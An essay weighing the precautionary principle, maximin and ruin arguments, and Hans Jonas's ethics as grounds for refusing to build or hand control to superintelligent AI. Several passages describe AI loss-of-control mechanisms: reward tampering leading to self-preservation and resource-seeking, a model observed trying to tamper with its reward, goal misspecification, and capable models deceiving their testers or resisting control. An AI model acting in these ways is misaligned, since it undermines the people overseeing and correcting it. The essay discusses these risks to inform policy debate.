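# Should Humanity Refuse to Subordinate Itself to AI? The Argument for Precaution

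## What the claim says and what the precautionary principle is

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven the harm. German officials and scientists developed it in the 1970s to deal with air pollution, and diplomats later wrote it into environmental treaties. More recently, several writers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). In its most demanding form, their argument is that humanity should not subordinate itself to any technology that could bring about humanity's decline.

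Two people can accept that sentence and still disagree about nearly everything that should follow from it, because four of its words ("subordinate", "could", "decline" and "no") each have a mild and a severe sense.

### Four words

People subordinate themselves to a machine when they let it make decisions that they can no longer take back in practice. If they can still take the decisions back, they have only delegated them. A hospital delegates, for example, when it lets software rank its scans by urgency but leaves a radiologist free to reorder the list. Practical ability matters more here than legal right, since a right to overrule a system is of little use to an organisation that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work. Writers on AI often overlook the distinction. The philosopher Slavoj Zizek (2023) describes AI as a matter of "relinquishing control altogether", and ZNetwork's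 *Why Artificial Intelligence Must Be Stopped Now* complains that humanity is already "outsourcing its executive control" of finance, warfare, medicine and agriculture, although outsourcing is still delegation as long as the client can end the contract.

"Could" sets how likely, or how well supported, a threat has to be. Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022) argues that even a low probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) is unacceptable, because that probability must be multiplied by an enormous loss. On this view, "could" covers even very unlikely threats. The philosopher David Resnik's stricter version of the principle, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, requires a threat to be plausible. This means that there are scientific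 arguments for taking the hypothesis seriously, such as its explanatory power or its similarity to earlier cases. Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a plausible threat can still be very unlikely.

Decline here means a lasting reduction in humanity's numbers, abilities or power over its own future, whether sudden or gradual. Extinction is the clearest case. A less obvious one is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces their work and judgment, without any single takeover. People who count only extinction will look for the danger in future systems, while those who also count disempowerment may think the claim covers systems already used in offices and ministries.

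The remaining word, "no", allows no exceptions and no weighing. Its nearest formal counterpart is a rule that the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed in 2003 (also covered in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If an option has any probability above zero of an outcome worse than some fixed level, the decision-maker rules it out, then chooses among the rest by whatever method seems best. The benefits of the excluded option are never considered. "No technology unless the benefits are very large" is therefore a different view, because it brings back ordinary weighing.

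### Superintelligence and loss of control

Most of these writers have superintelligence in mind, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace such a system, either because it resists them or because they depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Edoardo Campanella (2024) illustrates the worry with what AI researchers call the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise, by chance, to the line that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world, gorillas included. This required no malice towards gorillas. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, regard AI that improves itself as the most dangerous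 kind, because each improvement might speed up the next until nobody can predict the result.

### Three readings of the claim

On its strictest reading, the claim is that nobody should build a system that could bring about human decline. The title of the ZNetwork essay states that conclusion. The word "subordinate" adds little to this reading, which locates the danger in the system's existence and not in the powers people grant it. The reading doesn't have to rest on risk alone. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asks whether there is a democratic majority anywhere for creating "god-like AI", and a person could oppose building it just because most people had never agreed to it.

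A more permissive reading allows people to build capable systems as long as they never give those systems control that people cannot take back. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for human control of AI at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to Kyler's August 2026 newspaper column, *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*. Guterres was speaking about warfare and surveillance, where the task is to keep a person in charge of existing systems. For superintelligence, the permissive reading depends on two assumptions: that people would notice they were losing the ability to take back control while they still had it, and that the system would leave them the choice. Anyone who doubts either assumption has a reason to return to the stricter reading, "do not build".

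The claim can also mean that people should neither build such a system nor hand it control until someone has shown that it is safe. Hunt and Yampolskiy take this view, at least for release to the public. They argue that companies should have to show that their AI products are safe, rather than the public having to show that they are not. The March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a similar but temporary restriction, a six-month pause on the most powerful models so that people could assess the dangers. A conditional refusal appeals to people who want the technology eventually, because evidence can lift it. But if nobody can say what evidence would be adequate, it may amount to a ban in practice.

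### From *Vorsorge* to Wingspread

All three readings borrow from older environmental policy. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, German scientists and policy-makers worked out the principle in the 1970s while trying to deal with *Waldsterben*, the death of forests, for which air pollution was one suspected cause. They called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for foresight or care in advance. It entered the Clean Air Act of 1974, and a 1985 report on the Act spelled out its elements. These included research and monitoring to detect hazards early, a general reduction of pollution, cleaner production, and action before full proof where the effects might be serious or irreversible. They also included a requirement that the cost of preventing a hazard not be out of proportion to the likely benefit.

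Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, distinguishes precaution from the ordinary prevention of danger in *Precautionary principle* (2021). The state prevents a danger when it can foresee damage with reasonable probability. It takes precautions earlier, to keep the danger from arising, and needs only plausible or serious indications of a risk to do so. Whoever is causing the suspected harm must then refute those indications. The principle allows responses ranging from collecting more information to prohibiting the activity.

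Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, dates the idea's first appearance in English-language documents to 1982, when the UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature. Under the charter, activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential harmful effects. Governments later settled on a much milder version in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under that principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off "cost-effective measures" to protect it.

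Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is the standard example of the weak version of the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take protective measures. Principle 15 rules out only this one argument for doing nothing. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, observe that someone who takes no precautions still fully complies with it, provided that they never give scientific uncertainty as their reason. A government could instead cite expense or competition with a rival state.

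The usual example of the strong version came from a meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin, in January 1998. The 32 participants came from the United States, Canada and Europe and included scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators, according to the organisers' account (Science and Environmental Health Network, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). They agreed in the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) that when an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The statement does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

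Under the strong version of the principle, an activity that may cause serious harm must not go ahead until its proponents show it is safe. The participants did not write this rule, but readers infer it by combining the demand for precautionary measures with the sentence about proof.

Shifting the burden of proof changes who loses when evidence is missing. Missing evidence favours a factory if a regulator has to show that it is dangerous before stopping it, and favours the neighbours if the owner has to show that it is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a company has to show safety only up to some threshold, and that the argument is about how high to set it. It treats as a common misconception the view, sometimes held by critics, that a company must prove with certainty that its product is harmless, which no company could do. The burden of proof also affects whether companies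 look for risks. A company that must demonstrate safety has a reason to study its product, but it may prefer not to if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

### Damage, knowledge and remedy

"Weak" and "strong" are rough labels, because versions of the principle differ in several respects at once. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson proposed a finer analysis, which Turner and Hartzell summarise and build on. He argued that every version has three parts: a damage condition, which specifies how bad the harm must be; a knowledge condition, which specifies how well supported the link between the activity and the harm must be; and a remedy, which follows if both conditions hold. The remedy can be as light as funding research on alternatives or as heavy as stopping the activity. The table applies this analysis to Rio, to Wingspread and to a 1990 declaration by the countries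 around the North Sea, as reproduced by the European Environment Agency.

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea, 1990 | Potentially damaging effects of persistent, toxic substances that build up in living things | No scientific proof of a causal link needed | Action to avoid the effects |
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | No delay of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
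| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to human health or the environment | A threat of harm, even with some causal links unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |

The North Sea countries asked for less evidence than the governments at Rio did, but only for a narrow class of substances, so their versions of the principle can't be ranked on a single scale of strength.

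For AI, people define the principle's damage condition, knowledge condition and remedy in ways that lead to opposite policies. In the Salon essay, the damage is the destruction of humanity and the rest of the biosphere, and even a low probability satisfies the knowledge condition. ZNetwork's remedy is a halt to development. Combining these produces a ban that would be hard to lift, because researchers would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe almost to zero.

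Another version of the principle sets the damage condition at serious harm of any kind, including harm that AI systems already do. The knowledge condition is a reasoned expectation of harm, which people revise as they learn more, and the remedy is new institutions and concrete steps against risks that have not yet materialised. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* takes roughly this position, arguing that extreme risks belong in the conversation but should not dominate it. It also explicitly applies the precautionary principle, and no ban follows. Quoting the strong wording does not commit anyone to a ban either. Kyler, who directs an environmental group in Georgia, cites the Wingspread text and recommends rigorous evaluation of dangers in advance, together with controls on surveillance, opaque generative systems and weapons without direct human control, but no general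 halt.

Of the three slots, the knowledge condition is the hardest to apply to AI. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, considers the damage condition "surely met", since many experts think AI could do very grave harm, but doubts that the evidence passes the knowledge threshold while experts disagree so sharply. Among remedies, Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its extent, and arranging in advance to repair it afterwards. "Do not build" is abstention, while keeping control revocable aims to make the harm less likely or smaller. Repair is a reasonable plan for many kinds of pollution but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to carry it out.

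### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

What people know about a threat also limits how they can reason about it. Under risk, in the technical sense, they know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. The European Environment Agency gives the example of asbestos from 1965 onwards, when the diseases it caused and their likelihood were both known. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Antibiotics in animal feed have been an example since 1969, because scientists knew that the practice might breed resistance to the drugs in humans but not how likely this was. Under ignorance, people do not know all the possible outcomes. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, were an example before 1974, because their damage to the ozone layer came as a surprise.

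The argument in Salon treats superintelligence as a risk, because it multiplies a probability by a loss and so needs a figure for the probability, however small. Ethics Unwrapped describes experts who fear a catastrophe but cannot confidently quantify its likelihood, which is closer to Knightian uncertainty. Some of the danger may count as ignorance, if a system more capable than its makers can do harm in ways none of them has thought of. Which category AI falls into matters a good deal, because the familiar method of weighting outcomes by their probabilities cannot be used without those probabilities.

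### The positions

Some defenders of precaution argue that when nobody can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, people should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Others hold that it would be wrong to hand control to machines even if they governed well. Advocates of building AI reply that people would lose too much by refusing, because they would go without the cures and prosperity that AI might bring. Critics of the precautionary principle consider it too vague to guide policy, or think it contradicts itself. A middle group, which takes European law as one model, would keep the principle but make precautions proportionate to the threat.

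## The case for precaution when the odds of catastrophe are unknown

Maximin doesn't require probabilities, because the decision-maker compares only the worst outcome of each option. It would be an absurd rule for everyday life. Someone who followed it strictly would never drive to a wedding, because driving could end in a fatal crash, while staying home could lead to little worse than missing the wedding. People who use maximin to argue for precaution about AI therefore need to show that the rule makes sense for some unusual decisions, and that building very powerful AI is one of them.

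### When maximin makes sense

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of such decisions in his 1971 theory of justice. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they would choose rules that protect whoever ended up worst off. Rawls considered maximin a rule of thumb for situations that meet three conditions. The chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes (the odds condition). The chooser cares little or nothing for gains above the minimum that maximin secures (the gains condition). The rejected options could have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept (the outcomes condition). He added that the conditions work best in combination, and that the clearest case for using maximin is one in which all three hold to the highest degree.

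*A core precautionary principle* (Gardiner, 2006) applies this reasoning to environmental policy. In its example, a person must choose between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favors B because a slap is much better than a bullet, and almost everybody would agree with that choice.

Changing any one feature can change the answer. If the person learns that A has a 99.99999% chance of paying the $100, while B has a 99.99999% chance of ending in the slap, A looks better, because the risk of the bullet is only one in ten million. If the odds stay unknown but A might pay for an operation that saves the person's child, the person might well choose A. And if the worst outcome of A were a bruise, most people would choose A for the extra $50.

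Under Gardiner's "Rawlsian core precautionary principle", society should take precautions to avoid the worst case when all three conditions hold. He also requires the threat to be realistic. Without that requirement the rule would be useless, because anyone can imagine a disaster that follows from any option, including the cautious one. Resnik's plausibility requirement has the same effect in his version of the principle.

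Gardiner thought that climate change passed the test. The climate system is so complex that nobody can give reliable probabilities for the size, distribution and timing of the damage, and the damage might be catastrophic. On the gains condition, he argued that the cost of stabilising emissions was large in absolute terms but manageable for the world economy. This is looser than Rawls's version, which requires that people care little about the gains they give up. People may be able to manage without something and still care about it a lot, and this difference becomes important for AI.

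*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the central cases. It instead offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation, which no one could rank from weak to strong. If precaution has no core, then one argument for it does not apply to a technology that fails Rawls's conditions, but others may.

### Outcomes and odds

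AI satisfies the outcomes condition if extinction is a realistic possibility. It is less clear whether milder forms of decline would satisfy it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use "existential risk" to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI systems hold political control but let people run their private lives. Some people would find that future intolerable and others might prefer it to their present government, so it is hard to treat it as a worst case for everyone.

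Whether extinction is realistic depends on how it could happen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways humans could lose control of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that the system meets the goal as written but not as intended. A system may learn a goal that looks right in training and testing but diverges from the intended one in use. It may also gain control of the mechanism that rewards it, which would give it reason to preserve itself and acquire resources to keep the rewards coming. Some people might also release a dangerous system on purpose.

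Bengio and colleagues note that nobody has proved these scenarios impossible. That alone would not satisfy Gardiner, because the same is true of most fantasies. The mechanisms are better support, and one has a small precedent. A leading developer had already observed a model trying, without success, to tamper with its reward.

They say that the likelihood of such a catastrophe is very hard to ascertain, and that the precautionary principle exists for exactly this combination of extreme severity and unknown likelihood. As precedents, they cite geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Their remedy is milder than a general ban. They want people to evaluate risks carefully before taking them and to avoid innovating in ways that could be catastrophic. Yet the same passage cites a survey in which many machine-learning researchers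 put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence above 10%.

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) replies to the computer scientists who write as *AI Snake Oil*. They had argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI have no real basis and that governments should not limit people's freedom because of them. Tokson, a law professor, asks readers to imagine a regulator whose scientists warn that a new technology could cause enormous harm but cannot say precisely how likely this is. Few people would tell the regulator to wait for an exact figure. In such cases, Tokson argues, the regulator should follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

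But Tokson also defends the estimates, arguing that a forecaster can break the scenario into three parts, estimate the probability of each from precedent, and multiply the results. The forecaster can judge whether anyone will build an AI more capable than humans by looking at domains such as chess and Go, where machines already exceed us. Existing failures, such as a system trained to sort data quickly that found deleting it all was quickest, can help them judge whether the AI's goals would conflict with ours, and the fate of species that met more capable competitors can help them judge whether humans would die out. Tokson notes that the extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems.

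I don't think it is contradictory to say that the odds are unknown and that the threat is credible. Rough estimates like these can show that a threat is credible, as Gardiner requires, and still be too rough to multiply by a loss. If each of Tokson's three probabilities could lie anywhere between 10% and 90%, their product could lie between 0.1% and 73%. The argument does require the estimates to be rough without being worthless. If they are reliable, the odds condition fails, and policymakers should weigh costs and benefits in the usual way. (A reliable figure of 10% for extinction would probably justify caution without maximin.) If they are worthless, they cannot help to show that the threat is serious.

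### Going ahead without an answer

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats the missing odds as a reason for more restraint. He imagines a taxi passenger travelling with two close family members. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who at the time was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe. The model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. The driver also asks for the passenger's consent, while Altman does not ask the people he would put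 at risk.

The comparison is least convincing about the benefits. It is persuasive largely because five minutes are worth so little, which almost guarantees that it meets the gains condition. A driver rushing a dying patient to hospital might reasonably take the 1% risk.

His historical comparison concerns ignorance more directly. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first detonation of a nuclear weapon, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In a report dated 1946, three of them found ignition very unlikely but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". In 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was probably not yet capable of replicating and gathering resources on its own, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The people in charge went ahead with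 both the test and the model's release.

Physicists now know that the test could not have ignited the atmosphere, and a sceptic may take this as a warning about imaginary catastrophes feared by experts. Häggström's point is that the people who ordered the test did not yet know that ignition was impossible. They could at least calculate whether a fire in the atmosphere would sustain itself, whereas AI developers rely mostly on tests of their models. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might deceive its testers. He concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

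Cappelen and colleagues shift the burden of proof in another way. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must say which premise fails and how. They consider four answers, which they call survival stories:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau).
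- Humanity bans the research that would make it so (cultural plateau).
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us (alignment).
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight).

Each of the four stories has its own difficulty. Rapid progress, money and talent make a technical plateau less likely. A ban needs worldwide agreement among competitors who would each gain by breaking it. Powerful systems may compete with humans for resources or resist human attempts to control them. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems grew more powerful. The stories work like layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate that probability by taking the layers in order and asking how likely each is to hold if the earlier ones have failed.

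They conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk. Whether that confidence is unreasonable depends on how much risk counts as significant. If each layer has an even chance of holding, all four fail about 6% of the time. For the total risk to fall below 1%, each layer needs about a 68% chance of holding, which an optimist might reasonably defend. For it to fall below one in a million, each needs about a 97% chance, which would be much harder to defend for a technology that does not exist yet.

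Sceptics can also reject the method's assumption that destruction happens by default. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list of ways to avoid it may be incomplete. For example, well-behaved AI systems might restrain dangerous ones without humans noticing. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their model therefore gives an upper bound on the risk, although they doubt that the bound is far too high.

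### Small risks, taken repeatedly

Maximin gives no guidance about a catastrophe whose probability is known to be small. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make an argument that also covers this case. They reserve precaution for "ruin", harm that spreads through a whole system and from which it cannot recover. A gambler can keep playing after losing some money, but not after losing everything. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is fine for localised harm.

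The central claim is that small risks of ruin accumulate. If each round of an activity carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows.

| Risk of ruin each time | Survival after 10 times | After 100 times | After 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |

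Someone who takes a 1% risk of death once will very probably survive, but taking it 100 times leaves only about a 37% chance of survival, even though every decision looks the same as the first. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe* illustrates this with a man who may survive jumping off a two-storey building once but will die if he does it often enough.

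The argument holds only if the risk doesn't shrink too quickly from round to round. If the first round carries a 1% risk and each later round carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving is about 98% however many rounds there are. A long record of survival doesn't show whether the risk is shrinking quickly enough because, as Taleb and colleagues point out, we get evidence of ruin only when it is too late to use it.

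Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss, since its harm extends over all future time. Any chance of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This reasoning would also rule out ordinary acts. Häggström observes that crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914, but that is no reason to stay indoors. Taleb and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that some risks are practically zero, because life on Earth has survived countless natural variations over three billion years. Their argument then depends on how small a risk must be to count as practically zero. It also gives no reason to refuse a technology if refusal leaves some other risk of ruin in place, because both options then have an infinite expected loss.

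The claim about accumulation holds despite these problems, and it matters for AI because companies keep releasing new models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. Real releases are not independent. Developers may learn from each model how to make the next one safer, which would slow the accumulation of risk, but each model may also be more capable than the last, which would speed it up.

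Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, raises a problem for the precautionary principle, which does not specify whether to judge one decision or a whole series. A single new model adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle may not even permit a ban when that model is judged alone. But all the decisions to develop and deploy advanced AI may together add enough risk to call for caution. The principle can then support opposite conclusions about the same technology, and no single step clearly marks the point where caution becomes warranted.

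She finds this especially worrying for accumulative risks, a category she takes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. An accumulative catastrophe comes from a slow loss of resilience, whereas a decisive one, such as a nuclear war, is abrupt. For example, banks might hold less and less cash in reserve. For years they can borrow from each other and none fails, so nothing prompts stricter rules, until a shock brings down the whole system. If AI weakens institutions in this way, there may be no useful warning.

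Cappelen and colleagues agree with her about the politics but not about the principle. A sensible decision-maker considers how today's choice affects later ones. Each year of development embeds AI more deeply in society and makes it harder to stop, so that year's decision also carries part of the future risk. If the total risk keeps rising, it must eventually exceed whatever level the principle allows, even if nobody can identify when. The ruin argument supports them here. Whatever makes one small risk of ruin look reasonable will do the same for the next, so we should judge the policy of taking such risks. The practical difficulty remains, because each company decides only about its own next model and not about the whole series.

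### A duty of states

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that two principles of international law together already give states a positive obligation to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. The first is precaution, which they say has grown beyond environmental protection into a general principle covering any existential risk to humanity, even when the science is unsettled. The second is the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

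Other lawyers could reject a step in both parts of the argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal scope of the precautionary principle is still disputed, and a state could accept it for pollution but not for software. The duty they derive is to regulate and mitigate, which a state could fulfill without refusing to build powerful AI. Still, their argument does not require catastrophe to be likely. They say that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely, only too uncertain to dismiss.

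### Four objections to maximin

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is among the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, which he thinks can forbid every option at once. Yet *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (Sunstein, 2005) proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators who face catastrophic risks without probabilities might do best to follow maximin, choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He has since revisited the subject, using AI as one of his examples, and considered four objections, from weakest to strongest.

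The mildest objection is that the argument is trivial. If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, of course it should pay the dollar. Real decisions are seldom like that. Cutting emissions at any cost would raise energy prices and push people into poverty, and Sunstein says that eliminating the worst case for AI would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner's best reply is that he never required the sacrifice to be negligible, only manageable compared with the disaster it averts, as he thought it was for climate change. That keeps his principle from being trivial, but someone then has to compare the sacrifice with the disaster, a comparison that maximin was supposed to avoid.

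Economists also objected to Rawls that only a person infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Suppose one option gives a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while the other gives a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which seems foolish. Gardiner can answer that his principle does not apply here because the chooser knows the odds. Sunstein rejects the objection for the same reason, but he thinks the objection regains some force when the odds are partly known. If regulators knew that the probability of disaster lay between 0.02% and 0.05%, spending without limit to remove the risk would be hard to justify.

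Other economists, among them Milton Friedman, have denied that Knightian uncertainty exists. They argue that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign to events, so everyone who makes choices has such probabilities. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and that this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the similar example of a political scientist who is persuaded to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The scientist can produce a number, but nobody would act on it. This fits Gardiner's wording, since he asks whether people have *reliable* information about the odds. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for choosing.

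The most serious objection, in Sunstein's view, is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range, such as above 1% but below 5%, and the narrower the range, the weaker the case for ignoring probabilities. Gardiner can accept this, because Rawls had already restricted maximin to special circumstances, and the rule can still be right for those cases even if they are rare. The question is then whether AI is one of them. Sunstein accepts that exotic cases arise and that we are living with some now. Tokson's three factors produced an enormous range, which suggests that AI may be such a case, though better evidence could narrow the range.

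Sunstein concludes that even without probabilities, regulators can ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, which almost nobody would do. A society also could not apply maximin to every danger, because spending heavily to remove one uncertain catastrophe after another might leave it nothing for serious harms it knew to be 90% likely. Sunstein finds maximin most attractive when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and the gains are similar. He considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

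### What refusal would have to give up

The gains condition, which requires that people care little about the gains they would give up, is the weakest of Rawls's conditions for AI. Extinction clearly satisfies the outcomes condition, and the odds are unreliable enough that the odds condition is at least arguably met. But people who expect AI to cure diseases or end poverty care more than a little about those gains, and someone who is already ill may care about them more than anything else. Gardiner's looser test does not settle the matter, because whether a sacrifice is manageable depends on how large the gains would have been.

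The condition also holds only if refusal secures an acceptable minimum. Aaronson was willing to accept a 2% risk partly because AI might save us from some of the many other things that threaten humanity. If he is right, refusing AI could also end in extinction, perhaps through a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. Both options would then have the same worst outcome, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either. Defenders of maximin would have to argue that such a pandemic is not a realistic extinction threat, or take probabilities into account after all.

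A more promising repair is to change the options. Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own, so that people need not choose between powerful AI and no powerful AI. It could help researchers form hypotheses and design experiments in medicine and other fields, and it could check the actions that other AI systems propose and block dangerous ones. If such a system can deliver most of what people want from AI, people lose much less by giving up autonomous agents, and the choice begins to resemble Gardiner's example of $50 against $100.

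But Scientist AI is still a research plan. Its designers discuss in their paper how agency might emerge in it unintentionally, and they expect that others may build agents anyway. Until someone shows how much a non-agentic system can do, nobody knows how much people would lose by refusing agentic ones. Maximin is therefore a better argument for avoiding highly capable autonomous agents while safer designs are available than for refusing powerful AI altogether.

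## The case against handing control to machines

Suppose an AI system governed the world well, keeping the peace, curing diseases and killing nobody, but no one could ever remove it from power. Maximin gives little reason to refuse such a system if nothing terrible ever happens under it. Several writers would refuse it anyway, because they think people do wrong when they give up control of their own future, even if they live comfortably afterwards.

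### Jonas on what nobody may gamble

The German-born American philosopher Hans Jonas gave this idea its best-known philosophical form in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English). He was writing about pollution, population growth and genetic engineering, not AI. His rule is that nobody may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". This forbids risking extinction, and also risking a future in which people survive but no longer live what Jonas calls a genuine human life.

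When forecasts of a technology's effects conflict, Jonas gives priority to the bad one. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, says this is because the stakes are enormous and nobody can predict the results of modern technology well enough. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* adds that, for Jonas, small decisions become part of common practice and set off further changes that nobody planned.

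Jonas allows a leader to stake everything only to prevent the worst evil, not to improve a life that is already bearable, because people can live without the greatest good. Under this rule, a company may not build superintelligence to make people richer, but a government might be allowed to build it as the only defence against a deadly pandemic.

Jonas also uses fear to find out what people value, a method he calls the "heuristics of fear". People often notice that they care about something only when they see it threatened. Fear of a violent death comes naturally, but few people fear for someone who will be born in two hundred years, so Jonas thinks we have a duty to imagine what could happen to such people until it moves us. He also thinks it unfair to mock people for predicting a disaster that never came, since their aim was to prevent it. This view is fair to forecasters, but it also makes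 bad forecasts very hard to discredit.

Jonas's argument that humanity must continue starts from the fact that living things pursue ends. He holds that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that existence is therefore better than non-existence. He gives human beings a special place because only they can take responsibility for other living things. He concludes that our first duty is to keep responsibility possible in the world, which requires that humans go on existing (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*).

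Because of this conclusion, the argument also applies to an AI that harms nobody. If machines made every important decision, people might be safe and well fed, but they would be responsible for very little. Jonas came close to discussing this case when he criticised the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who hoped that technology would remove all drudgery until work and hobbies became the same thing. Jonas replied that people would then know that what they did "does not really matter", because they could postpone it or do it badly without harming anyone. He thought they would lose their dignity as a result.

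Our descendants might not mind losing their dignity. Jonas answers that their failure to protest would be "the gravest accusation" against us, because we might have shaped their wishes ourselves. This is a serious point about AI systems that influence what people want, but it also means that nothing future people said in favour of their lives could count as evidence against Jonas.

Jonas's justification for his rule is weaker than the rule itself. Dinneen points out that Jonas admitted in an endnote that his basic axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives". Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, argues that Jonas needed a rational metaphysics that did not rely on religion, but never quite established one. People can still accept the rule on the more modest ground that the human future also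 belongs to later generations, so no single generation has the right to gamble it away.

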